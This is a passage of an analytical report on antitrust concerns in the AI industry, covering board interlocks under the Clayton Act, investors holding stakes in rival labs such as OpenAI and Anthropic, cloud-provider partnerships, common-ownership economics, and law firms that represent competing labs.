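Section 8 of the Clayton Act applies to a "person", which the Act defines to include corporations. An investment firm could therefore count as the person serving on both boards, with its partners acting as its deputies. The FTC and the Justice Department have endorsed this theory, but the courts have been more cautious.

In 1974 the government argued that a bank sat on competing boards through its people. A federal court in Ohio called this a "novel theory" and said the answer would depend on how much control the bank had over those people. In 1994 the Justice Department obtained a consent decree, a settlement that a court approves, against a labor union that had placed two members on the boards of competing airlines. But a settlement does not bind other courts, and the Supreme Court has declined to decide the question.

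The fullest discussion is in *Reading International v. Oaktree Capital Management*, a 2003 New York decision. The court imagined a director, Gepetto, who cannot legally join a rival's board and so gets an associate, Pinocchio, elected instead. Pinocchio votes as Gepetto directs and wears a hidden radio so Gepetto can hear the meetings. The court considered it obvious that Gepetto was really serving on both boards. But in a real case, a plaintiff must prove that the directors are "puppets or instrumentalities" of their firm rather than acting as individuals.

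Miles and colleagues think many venture partners would meet this test. They divide control into the power to monitor, instruct and punish. Boards meet only occasionally, while a firm can instruct its partners throughout the week and dismiss those who disobey. Monitoring is harder because board meetings are private, though the firm can see whether the company moves in the direction the firm wanted.

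Their argument is stronger for a junior employee than for a founder of the firm, whom the other partners may be unable to instruct or dismiss. A partner who harmed a company by following the firm's orders would also breach their duty to that company. A court might therefore want evidence of actual instructions, such as emails, before concluding that the firm controlled an experienced investor's decisions.

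### The Andreessen Horowitz inquiry

The Justice Department may soon have to decide how broadly to apply the theory. In August 2026 Bloomberg reported that the department was investigating the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to *The DOJ is investigating Andreessen Horowitz over competing board seats* (Stan, 2026). Co-founder Ben Horowitz sits on the board of Databricks, and partner Martin Casado sits on the board of Fivetran. The firm has invested in both companies, which sell software that helps businesses collect, organize and analyze data.

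Bloomberg's sources said the inquiry was nearly a year old. It began at about the same time as the department's review of Fivetran's plan to buy another data company, dbt Labs, where Casado also had a board seat. The department approved that purchase without conditions, and Fivetran completed it in June 2026, but the board inquiry continued. The department can approve a merger because it is unlikely to harm competition and still pursue a Section 8 violation, which does not require any harm.

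The department had not made a final decision in August, and the sources said it might take no action. The inquiry was still open on November 18, according to Garfinkle (2026) in *The $17 billion DoorDash-Instacart deal puts a spotlight on a16z* (a16z is Andreessen Horowitz). The account of how the inquiry began comes from anonymous sources, and an investigation does not establish that anyone broke the law.

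The outcome could affect the five leading AI developers, though neither Databricks nor Fivetran is one of them. Marc Andreessen sits on Meta's board, so a ban on partners from one firm sitting on rival boards would keep his firm's other partners off the boards of OpenAI and Anthropic unless an exemption applied. If the department drops the case, investors will have less reason to avoid such appointments.

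The venture firm Sequoia Capital has partners on the boards of both DoorDash and Instacart, a more public example of the same kind of tie. Alfred Lin sits on DoorDash's board, and Ravi Gupta is lead independent director of Instacart, a grocery delivery company. On October 29, 2026, DoorDash agreed to buy Instacart for about $17 billion. Mark Lemley, who co-wrote *Anticompetitive Directors*, told Fortune that directors with ties to two rivals may discourage them from competing or encourage them to merge, "eliminating competition altogether".

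The merger does not show that Sequoia arranged it or that its partners shared confidential information. Instacart's board unanimously approved the sale at a price 26% above the shares' value before reports of a possible deal. The companies had also discussed combining in 2021 and stopped because of antitrust concerns. Two large delivery businesses could have reasons to merge regardless of who sat on their boards. But the tie complicates the bargaining over price. If Sequoia had a larger financial interest in one company, it could gain from a price that was worse for the other company's shareholders. The deal still needs approval from Instacart's shareholders and from regulators, and the companies expect to complete it in late 2027 or the first half of 2028.

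### How common are interlocks?

Earlier studies covered only publicly traded companies, and some treated all companies in the same industry as competitors. A sink maker and a toilet maker could count as rivals because both sell plumbing supplies. Miles and colleagues used data from PitchBook, which tracks both private and public investments. They matched 75,028 companies with an office in North America with records on 454,334 investors and 3.8 million people.

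PitchBook lists each company's competitors, based on research by its staff, lists from another data provider, and search data, such as the names that appear after someone types "Uber vs." into a search engine. Miles and colleagues counted two companies as competitors if either was on the other's list. They then looked for people who served on the boards of two competitors, and for investment firms that had a different person on each board.

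The study had the names of only 3.5 directors per company on average, while public companies have about 11. A missing name can hide an interlock, so the study also calculated the results for companies with at least five known directors.

| Group | Companies | Individual interlock | Investor-level interlock | Either kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one known director | 75,028 | 3.1% | 3.9% | 5.4% |
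| At least five known directors | 21,294 | 8.1% | 9.9% | 13.4% |
| Information technology, at least five | 5,985 | 9.5% | 13.7% | 16.9% |
| Software only, at least five | 4,534 | 10.5% | 15.6% | 18.9% |
| Drugs and biotechnology, at least five | 2,490 | 18.2% | 24.6% | 30.1% |

The last column is smaller than the sum of the two before it because some companies had both kinds. Among the 21,294 companies with at least five known directors, 991 had both.

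The article is inconsistent about one of its main figures. Its introduction refers to 2,309 instances of a person sitting on two competing boards, but its results table shows 1,777 such interlocks, involving 2,309 companies. The table must be right. The interlocks would involve 3,554 companies if no company appeared more than once, but some appear in several. Fortune reported the figures correctly.

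The detailed results don't support the introduction's claim that about 65% of the individuals with seats on competing boards lead funds that invest in those same companies. An investment firm employed the shared director in 67.4% of individual interlocks, but the employer had a known stake in at least one of the two companies in only 44.8% of all individual interlocks, and in both in 36%. Financial links were more common in investor-level interlocks, where the firm had invested in at least one company in 77.7% of cases and in both in 56.8%.

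Miles and colleagues plausibly conclude that many companies are breaking the law, but the 8.1% figure does not measure violations. The board data include observers and advisory members, whom the ban may not cover. A startup may name Google as a competitor while selling almost nothing, and the researchers could not check whether each pair competed enough to exceed the 2% and 4% limits. Some of the companies were parents and subsidiaries, though leaving out all majority-owned subsidiaries lowered the combined figure only from 13.4% to 12.9%.

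Other errors push the estimate down. Even the companies with at least five known directors probably have other directors missing from the data. The true rate of illegal interlocks could be higher or lower than 8.1%, but shared directors would be rare only if the errors were very large.

There is less evidence that these ties change what companies do, especially for investor-level interlocks, whose effect on competition nobody has measured directly. The closest study, by Radhakrishnan Gopalan and two colleagues, examined competing companies whose directors met on the board of an unrelated third company. Afterward, the competitors raised prices about a quarter as much as companies that shared a director, and their new product introductions fell about half as much. Miles and colleagues suspect that partners at one investment firm have a greater effect, because they see each other more often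 and share the firm's profits. But companies whose businesses are already changing in similar ways may also choose directors from the same circles, which would produce some of the same pattern.

A study of Italian banks gives better evidence of cause and effect, because a change in the law ended the ties. After Italy banned banks from sharing directors, interest rates on loans fell. This finding may not carry over well to AI companies, which compete mainly on new products.

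### The case for allowing interlocks

The most serious objection to a strict ban is that good directors are scarce. Yaron Nili, a law professor at Duke University, argues that directors who sit on several boards bring experience and contacts that others lack. Startups with venture investors on their boards are more likely to go public and less likely to fail, though this may be because investors choose better startups. Miles and colleagues accept that expertise could outweigh the danger in some new industries.

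However, they found no study in which sharing directors with a competitor led to better products. One unpublished paper found instead that companies with overlapping directors leak intellectual property and make their products more alike. A study of Italian technology companies found that industry expertise on a board helped innovation up to a point, beyond which more expertise was associated with less innovation.

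The ban stops frontier AI's few experts from serving on two competing boards at once, but each can still serve on one. Not every seat needs a specialist, as OpenAI's recent appointment of two bank executives shows. Miles and colleagues would be most willing to allow an interlock where experts are scarce and the industry has many competitors, but frontier AI has few competitors.

Investors also point out that companies change. Andreessen Horowitz invested in Databricks and Fivetran before Databricks introduced Lakeflow, the product that made them competitors, according to CFi.CN's *司法部调查a16z董事会利益冲突 AI数据赛道引关注* (2026), a brief Chinese news item. If that is correct, it is much less likely that the firm planned to weaken competition. The defense is temporary, though, because the law allows only one year to fix the problem.

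That year can be hard to measure. A company may announce a product, test it with a few customers and start charging for it months later, and competition could have begun at any of these points. This problem could arise often in AI, where a lab that sells a general model may launch a coding assistant and start competing with a startup that had been its customer. An investor with partners on both boards would then have to choose which seat to give up, perhaps when the startup most needed experienced help.

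An information barrier might let an investment firm keep seats on both boards. The CFi.CN item raises the possibility that Andreessen Horowitz could separate Horowitz and Casado with such a barrier. The two partners would not discuss the companies, and neither would have access to the other's files. A barrier cannot work when one person sits on both boards, because that person already has both companies' information.

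An information barrier between two partners could reduce leaks and also help their firm in court, because it is harder to prove that the firm controls both directors if it cannot learn what happens on one of the boards. The barrier would do less to protect competition. Each partner may still share in the profits from both investments, so even a partner who knows nothing about the competitor's plans can hesitate to recommend competing aggressively with a company that the firm partly owns. Outsiders would also find it difficult to check whether the partners respected the barrier.

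### Proposals to change the law

The government cannot act against interlocks it does not know about, and private companies often do not publish lists of their directors. Miles and colleagues propose requiring companies to notify the FTC or the Justice Department before appointing someone who might create an interlock. The appointment would have to wait for officials to review it, as large mergers already do. Officials could approve a useful director in writing, and the rule could apply only to large companies or to industries with a lot of innovation.

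Prior notice would probably help more with startups than with the top AI labs, whose directors are mostly public knowledge. It would help more with the labs if it also covered board observers, who receive less attention. It would also add some delay and paperwork, including for many harmless appointments.

They also want courts to treat most investor-level interlocks as violations, at least when the firm has invested in one of the companies. Eventually they would prefer a per se rule, under which nobody would have to prove that the firm controlled the partners who sat on the boards. This rule would be much easier to enforce, but it would also force some investors to give up seats even where their partners had acted independently and no information had passed between the boards.

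Another change would extend the ban to likely future competitors. Among companies with at least five known directors, 23.2% of those without revenue had an interlock of either kind, compared with 12.8% of those with revenue. This matters in AI because a new lab can raise a lot of money and hire leading researchers before it sells anything. At present, a director of an established lab could sit on the new lab's board, learn its plans and steer it toward a different market or a sale. But future competitors are hard to define. Many AI startups say they want to build general-purpose AI, so a loose definition could cover nearly all of them.

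Nili proposes narrowing the law by enforcing it only in concentrated industries, where a few companies make most of the sales, and by letting companies apply for permission to share a director. Miles and colleagues object that the law should prevent concentration as well as respond to it, because an industry is hard to open up again once a few companies control it. The two positions may differ little for the leading AI labs, which are so few that a ban limited to concentrated industries would probably still cover them.

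These changes would do little about the weak penalty. Miles and colleagues therefore suggest that courts count an interlock as evidence of collusion when there are other signs of it, such as prices that stay high while costs fall. The shared director would show that the companies had an opportunity to collude, and a shared investor would help show a motive. Collusion is a crime, with fines of up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company, or twice the illegal gain if greater. Customers can also sue for three times their losses. A company that now expects at worst to replace a director would therefore have a much stronger reason to avoid the appointment. A court would still need evidence of an actual agreement.

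## What changes when one investor backs several rival labs?

Section 8 of the Clayton Act does not apply to an investor who owns part of two rival labs but sits on neither board. Section 7 forbids share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, but it exempts people who buy shares only as an investment and do not use them to weaken competition. Investors have therefore been fairly free to back several labs at once, and until recently custom limited them more than the law did.

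### How the old norm broke

Venture capital firms traditionally picked one company in each new market, bought a large stake, joined the board and gave advice. Accel owned 11.4% of Facebook when it went public and Benchmark owned 11% of Uber, and each had a partner on the board, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Silicon Valley’s big money is about to get a lot bigger* (2026). A founder could speak openly to such an investor because the investor had little reason to help a competitor.

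The norm against investing in rival companies was never absolute. Eldar and Grennan (2024), in *Common Venture Capital Investors and Startup Growth*, point out that venture portfolios tend to include many startups from the same industry, though companies in the same industry need not be direct rivals. SoftBank put billions into ride-hailing companies around the world about a decade ago, but in the United States it backed Uber and not Lyft, according to WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides*. By October 2024, Sequoia Capital and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in both OpenAI and xAI. Venture capitalists said at the time that companies rarely insisted on exclusivity, according to an article quoted by OODA Loop.

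Sound Ventures, Hollywood talent manager Guy Oseary's firm, was one of the first to back both OpenAI and Anthropic. It already owned part of OpenAI when Dario Amodei pitched Anthropic to Oseary at his home around 2023. A person familiar with the talks told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that the firm got permission from both Amodei and Sam Altman before investing.

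In 2026, some of OpenAI's most committed backers also invested in its rival Anthropic. Sequoia had invested in OpenAI since 2021, and Altimeter Capital had called OpenAI its biggest bet ever. In January, Storyboard18's *Sequoia backs Anthropic in massive funding round despite AI portfolio conflicts* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Sequoia was joining a round at Anthropic. Three weeks later, Bloomberg's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) reported that Altimeter was backing Anthropic too. Altimeter planned to invest more than $200 million, according to an anonymous source in Communications Today's *VCs break taboo by backing both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI battle*. Both firms joined OpenAI's next round in March, and in May they were two of the four lead investors in a $65 billion round at Anthropic.

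The usual explanation for why investors back rival labs is the amount of money involved. OpenAI has raised more than $180 billion from roughly 230 investors and Anthropic more than $130 billion from roughly 300, while Facebook raised $2.4 billion before it went public. Kyle Stanford, who directs venture capital research at the data firm PitchBook, told WIRED that each investor now owns such a small part of a lab that conflicts matter less. Tom Nicholas, a historian of venture capital at Harvard, concluded from the overlap that few investors are convinced that one company will take the whole market, or know which one it would be. The economist Steve Kaplan thought some firms feared missing out.

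The size of the rounds explains why labs accepted investors who also backed their rivals better than it explains why investors wanted to back several labs. Menlo Ventures raised $750 million for Anthropic in 2024 by pooling many smaller investors in a fund it controlled, and Thrive Capital did something similar for OpenAI. According to PitchBook's data, neither firm has backed the other's lab. Matt Murphy, a Menlo partner, told WIRED that his firm never considered OpenAI because Menlo does not support direct competitors. Thrive's founder, Joshua Kushner, has described his firm as "serial monogamists". So a firm could raise large sums and still back only one lab, if it was willing to risk choosing the wrong one.

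### Which investors own part of more than one lab

WIRED counted about 90 investors in both OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026, using PitchBook's data, and the New York Times counted at least 95 in September. That is roughly 40% of OpenAI's investors and a third of Anthropic's. The count misses some investors, since WIRED found that PitchBook's list of OpenAI investors omitted Amazon. It also includes investors with hardly any connection to either company, such as funds that bought a few shares from employees. Madrona, a venture firm, came to own part of both labs by accident when OpenAI bought one startup in its portfolio and Anthropic bought another.

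The labs' own announcements are firmer evidence. OpenAI (2026) named 28 backers of its March round, and 19 of them also appear in the investor lists Anthropic (2026) published in February or May. For xAI, the table uses the investors the company named in January, as reported in Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Closed $20 Billion Funding With Nvidia Backing* (2026), and earlier stakes reported by OODA Loop and Analytics India Magazine. It also includes BlackRock, which xAI named as an investor in its $6 billion round of December 2024. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since gone public, so some of these investors may have sold their shares.

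| Labs | Investors the labs named themselves | Investors with at least one stake taken from the press or PitchBook |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | BlackRock, Fidelity, MGX, Nvidia | Sequoia Capital |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Altimeter, Amazon, Appaloosa, Blackstone, Coatue, D1 Capital, D. E. Shaw Ventures, Dragoneer, Insight Partners, Microsoft, Sands Capital, T. Rowe Price, Temasek, TPG | Emerson Collective, Founders Fund, Greylock, Redpoint Ventures, Sound Ventures |
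| OpenAI and xAI | None | Andreessen Horowitz, ARK Invest |
| Anthropic and xAI | Qatar Investment Authority | None |

Meta and Alphabet are missing from the table because anyone can buy their shares. If they are included, BlackRock has held stakes in all five leading developers. Google owns part of Anthropic, but it is doubtful that it has invested in OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer lists Google as a shareholder in both labs, while OpenAI's announcement mentions it only as a supplier of cloud computing.

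In a table like this, a fund with a few thousand shares looks the same as one that led a round. About 30 of the investors WIRED counted are hedge funds, private equity firms or wealth managers, which commonly spread their investments and seldom advise the companies they invest in.

### What an investor can learn

An investor's information rights depend on what it negotiated. A firm that leads a round can ask for regular accounts, budgets and meetings with management, whereas someone who buys shares from a former employee may get none of these. Stanford expects investors with tiny stakes to see less of a lab's internal information and have less influence over the lab. If he is right, most of the 95 shared investors have little to leak, and the concern is limited to the few that invested the most.

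Suppose an investor receives accounts from both lab A and lab B. A's accounts show how much of each dollar of sales is left after paying for computing, and so how far A could cut its prices before losing money. If the investor advises B against a price war, B learns something about A that it could not have found out for itself, even if the investor never shares the figure. The investor's decisions can also reveal information. If it sees both sets of accounts and puts new money into only one lab, outsiders can infer something about the other.

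Labs can require investors to ask permission before backing a rival, as Sound Ventures did, or sell them shares without votes or board seats. OpenAI tried a broader measure.

### OpenAI's request to its investors

In October 2024, while raising $6.6 billion from Thrive Capital, Tiger Global and others, OpenAI asked investors in the round not to fund five competitors, according to sources in Reuters' *OpenAI asks investors to avoid five AI startups including Sutskever's SSI* (2024). The Decoder's *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion, asks investors to avoid funding rivals* (2024) lists the five as Anthropic, xAI, Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence, and the AI search companies Perplexity and Glean, and notes that the request was not legally binding. OpenAI was in a position to ask because investors wanted more shares than it was selling.

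The idea was at least a year and a half old by then. techyes' *Highlights musk v altman openai*, a log of exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit, includes a message whose sender argued that OpenAI had enough leverage to ask new investors for a "soft promise" not to invest in competitors. Greg Brockman replied that he would ask Patrick Collison, the head of Stripe, if he wanted to buy shares on that condition. The same exchange mentions a board member who had co-founded Inflection, evidently Reid Hoffman, so it dates from before Hoffman left OpenAI's board in March 2023.

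Altman later described the 2024 terms under oath in Musk's lawsuit, TechCrunch reported in January 2026. He denied that OpenAI had generally barred its investors from backing rivals. He said investors with continuing access to OpenAI's confidential information were told they would lose that access if they made non-passive investments in competitors.

Both accounts could be true, since a company can informally ask investors for loyalty while placing formal conditions only on access to its secrets. Altman's version protects against leaks but lets an investor put money wherever it likes. The version in the press would also make money scarcer for rivals, which could weaken competition. Anthropic has raised enormous sums since, so the request probably did it little harm, but a small startup that lost its only likely backer would have had a harder time.

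It is unclear how strictly OpenAI applied the condition. Leading a $65 billion round at a rival is hard to call passive, yet OpenAI had taken new money from Sequoia and Altimeter in March, about seven weeks after Anthropic named both as significant investors. OpenAI did not answer WIRED's questions about shared investors, and nothing public shows whether either firm lost access to OpenAI's information. In *Will OpenAI’s Investor Terms Hurt Anthropic—or Help It?*, Clark predicted in 2024 that investors outside OpenAI's round would keep funding several AI companies to hedge their bets. By 2026, some investors in the round were doing the same.

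### Cloud and chip companies as investors

A cloud company that rents computers to a lab can see much more of the lab's business than a venture firm, which sees what the lab chooses to report. The three biggest cloud companies, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, have all invested in labs while building their own AI models. The best evidence on these deals is the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based on internal documents that the agency ordered five companies to hand over. It covers three partnerships as they stood in September 2024, with some later public information.

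| Partnership | Reported investment | Cloud spending the lab promised in return |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money goes out as an investment and comes back as cloud revenue, which FTC staff call circular spending. This arrangement lowers the investor's risk. One cloud company reasoned in an internal document that if the lab it backed ran out of money, the company could still rent the computers to someone else or use them itself. The staff also found documents suggesting that more than one company saw the investment and the cloud contract as linked, though one company has said publicly that separate teams negotiated them.

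Cloud companies received detailed information from their partner labs. At least one reviewed its lab's weekly revenue trends and customer updates, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. Another company called such figures "very sensitive". In at least one partnership, employees spent most of their time working in the other company's teams, which one participant called "the primary vehicle" for passing on technology. At least one cloud company could see the output of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on it. One executive team saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive.

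Some contracts also gave the cloud company influence over the lab. At least one gave the company advance notice of important decisions. Another effectively stopped the lab from releasing a new model to its own customers before the model was available on the partner's cloud. The lab therefore could not launch a model without the partner, which was also a competitor, knowing beforehand.

The FTC staff blacked out most names, so readers often can't tell which company did what. A practice found in "at least one" partnership may not have existed in the other two. The staff did not decide whether anyone had broken the law or whether competition had suffered. What the labs got in return included engineering help, access to business customers, and discounts larger than some that the cloud companies advertise. A new lab without a rich partner might have found it hard to get enough computers.

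The FTC's commissioners disagreed about how much to infer from this. Lina Khan, then the chair, said in the FTC's announcement that such partnerships can lock labs in and expose information that undermines fair competition. Ferguson (2025) voted to publish the findings but, in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, objected to the chapter on possible consequences and told readers to skip it or treat it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that three partnerships and five companies were too few for predictions about an industry. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), considered the report's significance under the new administration uncertain. Britain's competition authority had also looked into Amazon's and Google's deals with Anthropic and closed both cases.

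Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have now all agreed to invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic. When the staff collected their evidence, Amazon had invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that Amazon has since agreed to put $50 billion into OpenAI as well, and Nvidia and SoftBank $30 billion each. *Amazon and Google have billions riding on Anthropic* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Microsoft has committed $5 billion to Anthropic and Nvidia $10 billion. If Amazon received the same kind of data from OpenAI that at least one cloud company received in 2024, it could have inside information on two rivals at once. There is no public evidence that it receives such data, but the 2024 findings show that a supplier can obtain it by bargaining for it.

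These investors also attach conditions to their money. Amazon will pay the last $35 billion only if OpenAI meets certain goals, such as going public before the end of 2028, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens the door to individual investors* (2026). Google has committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, of which $30 billion depends on milestones. Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over a decade. Even without a vote, a company that decides when the next payment arrives can expect the lab to be responsive.

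A supplier's interests differ from a fund's, however. A fund that owns part of two labs earns more if they avoid a price war. Amazon and Nvidia also earn money when labs buy computing power, so they gain when the labs race to train bigger models. Their stakes could make them favor higher AI prices but also faster development, and the second effect might matter more for safety.

### The common ownership model

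Economists have a standard way to estimate how shared shareholders could change a company's behavior. Ordinarily they assume that company A maximizes its own profit. Under common ownership they assume instead that A maximizes

profit of A + w × profit of B

where w is the weight that A's managers put on the profit of their rival. If w is 0, A competes as usual. If w is 1, A cares about B's profit as much as its own, as it would after a merger.

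The weight that A's managers give to B's profits comes from A's shareholders. Managers are supposed to serve their owners, and an owner with shares in both companies wants both to do well. If each shareholder's control over A is proportional to its stake, the weight is calculated by multiplying each shareholder's stake in A by its stake in B, adding up the results, and dividing that total by the sum of the squared stakes in A.

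Suppose an investor owns 10% of A and 5% of B, and thousands of tiny shareholders own the rest. The tiny shareholders can be ignored because the squares and products of their stakes are close to zero. The weight is (0.10 × 0.05) / 0.10², or 0.5. If a founder also owns 40% of A and none of B, this adds 0.16 to the bottom of the fraction and nothing to the top, so the weight falls to 0.005 / 0.17, or about 0.03.

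This difference in weight can change A's decisions. For example, a price cut might earn A an extra $100 million and cost B $250 million. The investor would gain $10 million through A and lose $12.5 million through B, so with a weight of 0.5, A does not cut its price. With the founder present, A counts only about $7 million of B's loss against its own $100 million gain, so it cuts the price.

The same formula gives an odd result for B. If B has no other large shareholder, its weight on A's profit is 0.005 / 0.05², or 2. B would then give up a dollar of its own profit to earn A anything more than 50 cents, because B's biggest shareholder owns more of A. No board that took its fiduciary duty seriously would do this, so the model is better read as a measure of the incentive to favor a rival than as a forecast of behavior.

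The formula also assumes that shares bring control, which they mostly do not at the leading labs. If control of a lab belongs entirely to someone who owns nothing in a rival, the weight is zero no matter how many investors the labs share. This is a strong reason to doubt that the 95 shared investors soften competition between OpenAI and Anthropic through their votes. They may still have influence through the money they provide, but the formula leaves that out. A lab that needs tens of billions of dollars every few months has to care what its backers think, at least until it can raise money on the stock market.

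Google's stake in Anthropic has a more direct effect. Court documents put the stake at about 14%, with a contractual ceiling of 15%, according to Nolan. It can affect Google's choices even if Google has no control over Anthropic. For every $100 in profit that Google's Gemini models take from Anthropic, the stake loses roughly $14 in value, so Anthropic's profit has a weight of about 0.14 in Google's decisions. Likewise, Microsoft owns roughly 27% of OpenAI, so OpenAI's profit has a weight of about 0.27 when Microsoft sells competing products. Both weights are far above the 0.03 in the example with a founder. They apply only to Google's and Microsoft's decisions, because neither lab owns a matching share of its investor.

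### The dispute over airlines

The best-known test of the theory concerns airlines, whose largest shareholders are often the same few asset managers. Azar, Schmalz and Tecu (2018), in *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership*, compared fares across US routes and estimated that shared ownership had raised them by 3% to 7%. To check that the shared shareholders were the cause, they used BlackRock's 2009 purchase of a rival asset manager, Barclays Global Investors, which changed who owned the airlines for reasons unrelated to the fare on any particular route.

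In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Dennis, Gerardi and Schenone reached the opposite conclusion. They mainly objected to how the earlier study measured common ownership on a route. The measure combines the airlines' shareholders with each airline's share of the passengers, which can move with fares for many reasons. When they separated the two parts, the link with fares came from the passenger shares, not the shareholders. The treatment of airlines in bankruptcy, whose shareholders have little say, also affected the result.

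In *Common Ownership and Competition in the Ready-to-Eat Cereal Industry*, Backus, Conlon and Sinkinson (2021) tested the model without that measure. They found that cereal prices looked more like those of companies that care only about their own profit than those of companies that also care about their rivals' profit.

The case that passive shareholders raise prices is weak on balance, and weaker still for AI. Nobody has explained convincingly how an index fund would get an airline to raise the fare on one route. The concern about AI labs is mainly about active investors, and airline studies provide little evidence about them either way.

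### Evidence from startups

Studies of venture capital fit the labs more closely, because venture investors sit on boards, give advice and decide who gets more money. *Exposed* (Pahnke, McDonald, Wang and colleagues, 2015) followed makers of minimally invasive surgical devices over 22 years. Companies that shared an investor with a competitor innovated less, which the paper attributes to information leaking through the investor.

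In *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency*, Li, Liu and Taylor (2023) studied drug startups. When a venture firm owned part of two companies with similar projects, it tended to hold back the one that was behind, by withholding money or steering the company toward something else. This can avoid wasteful duplication, but it may also leave patients with one drug instead of two competing ones. If investors in AI labs behaved the same way, they would save a lot of computing power and leave customers with fewer labs to choose from.

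Eldar and Grennan found the most favorable results. Several US states changed their laws at different times to let companies waive an investor's liability for pursuing conflicting business opportunities, so the researchers could compare startups before and after each change. The new laws led venture firms to invest more often in several startups from the same industry, and led more directors to serve on several startup boards. They also found that startups in those portfolios raised more capital, failed less often and had more successful sales or stock market listings.

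The main channel appeared to be the shared directors, which the researchers take as a sign that information moved between the companies. So the exchange of information that OpenAI tried to stop may be what helped these startups. This need not contradict the findings in *Exposed*. Most startups in one industry are not direct rivals, and a director can carry useful lessons between companies that sell different things. When companies sell the same thing, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, a director can carry damaging secrets from one to the other.

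A startup can also succeed without its customers benefiting. Two companies that compete less fiercely may both fail less often and be sold for more, so Eldar and Grennan's results are consistent with healthy learning and, to some extent, with weaker competition. The startups that gained were young, and their survival could depend on an experienced director's advice. A lab worth nearly a trillion dollars needs such help less and has more secrets to lose.

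## Can the same lawyers serve rival labs?

A lawyer for two labs can learn even more about them than an investor in both, including how they trained their models and which claims they most fear losing in court. The legal profession's rules still let a firm represent competitors in most matters. The firm must keep each client's secrets and needs both clients' consent before acting for one against the other. Labs depend on these rules because few lawyers specialize in AI copyright questions.

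### The Durie Tangri network

In 2023, the much larger firm Morrison Foerster acquired Durie Tangri, a small intellectual property firm in the Bay Area. More than 50 former Durie Tangri lawyers now have central roles in Silicon Valley's copyright disputes, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Have These Copyright Lawyers on Speed Dial* (2026). Morrison Foerster handles a third of OpenAI's federal litigation, more than any other firm. Five Durie Tangri alumni were among the nearly two dozen lawyers who represented Anthropic in the copyright case it settled for $1.5 billion in 2025. Bloomberg Law did not name the five or their firms, so the figures don't show whether Morrison Foerster worked for both labs.

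The firm's history explains much of the demand for its alumni. Durie Tangri worked on the decade-long lawsuit over whether Google could copy whole books without permission to build something new, a question close to the one raised by AI training. Joseph Gratz, a Durie Tangri alumnus at Morrison Foerster, has defended OpenAI in almost two dozen federal lawsuits. He told Bloomberg Law it was unsurprising that people who "had thought really hard about this before" got the work. A suit that 35 newspaper publishers filed against Microsoft and OpenAI in June 2026 brought the number of cases against AI companies to 121, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Platkin firm joins the AI copyright lawsuits in representing newspapers* (2026).

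Durie Tangri's founders left Keker, Van Nest & Peters in 2009. Keker now defends OpenAI in copyright cases too. Durie Tangri's alumni also include Mark Lemley, a Stanford professor who co-wrote *Anticompetitive Directors* and is a leading critic of ties between competitors.

A shared former employer is a weak tie. Lawyers who once worked together now have different employers and clients, and none has a right to see another's files. The network probably matters most when a company decides whom to hire.

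### Firms that work for more than one lab

Some ties are much closer because rival labs use the same individual lawyer. Andrew Gass, a partner at Latham & Watkins, has represented OpenAI, Anthropic, Perplexity, and the music generators Suno and Udio, according to Daily Journal's *Top Intellectual Property Lawyers 2026* (2026). *Practitioners* (Arnold, 2024), part of a Financial Times special report, also lists Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among his leading clients. Another article in that report describes him defending OpenAI against the New York Times while defending Anthropic against music publishers. Separate legal teams would not keep the two labs' information apart here, because Gass worked for both.

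The litigation firm Quinn Emanuel has represented both Elon Musk and OpenAI. Its partner Alex Spiro is one of Musk's best-known lawyers. OpenAI hired the firm in July 2026 to defend it against Apple, according to Law360's *Quinn Emanuel To Rep OpenAI In Apple Trade Secrets Fight*. Apple claims OpenAI worked with former Apple employees to take confidential information and speed up its hardware business. Apple has asked for a court order to stop OpenAI and two of those employees from using the information, according to Fortune's *OpenAI fires back at Apple* (2026). Musk used other lawyers, including Steven Molo, in his trial against OpenAI.

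The table lists these overlaps and three others. It draws on The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Expands Roster of Top Law Firms for High-stakes Lawsuits, Deals* (2026) for OpenAI's lawyers, Bar & Bench's *Which law firms are advising on Anthropic's IPO?* (2026) for Anthropic's, and Bloomberg Law's *Wachtell, Sullivan & Cromwell, MoFo Get AI Giants' Deal Work* (2025).

| Law firm | Work for one client | Work for another |
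|---|---|---|
| Latham & Watkins | OpenAI: copyright cases and a $4 billion credit line | Anthropic: music publishers' copyright case |
| Wilson Sonsini | Anthropic: its trust in 2023 and its stock market listing in 2026 | OpenAI: an insurer's claim that ChatGPT practiced law without a license |
| Quinn Emanuel | Elon Musk: investors' lawsuit over Twitter | OpenAI: Apple's trade secrets lawsuit |
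| Morrison Foerster | OpenAI: copyright cases and Musk's lawsuit | SoftBank: its $40 billion investment in OpenAI |
| WilmerHale | Meta: various legal work | OpenAI's board: a review of the 2023 dispute over Sam Altman |

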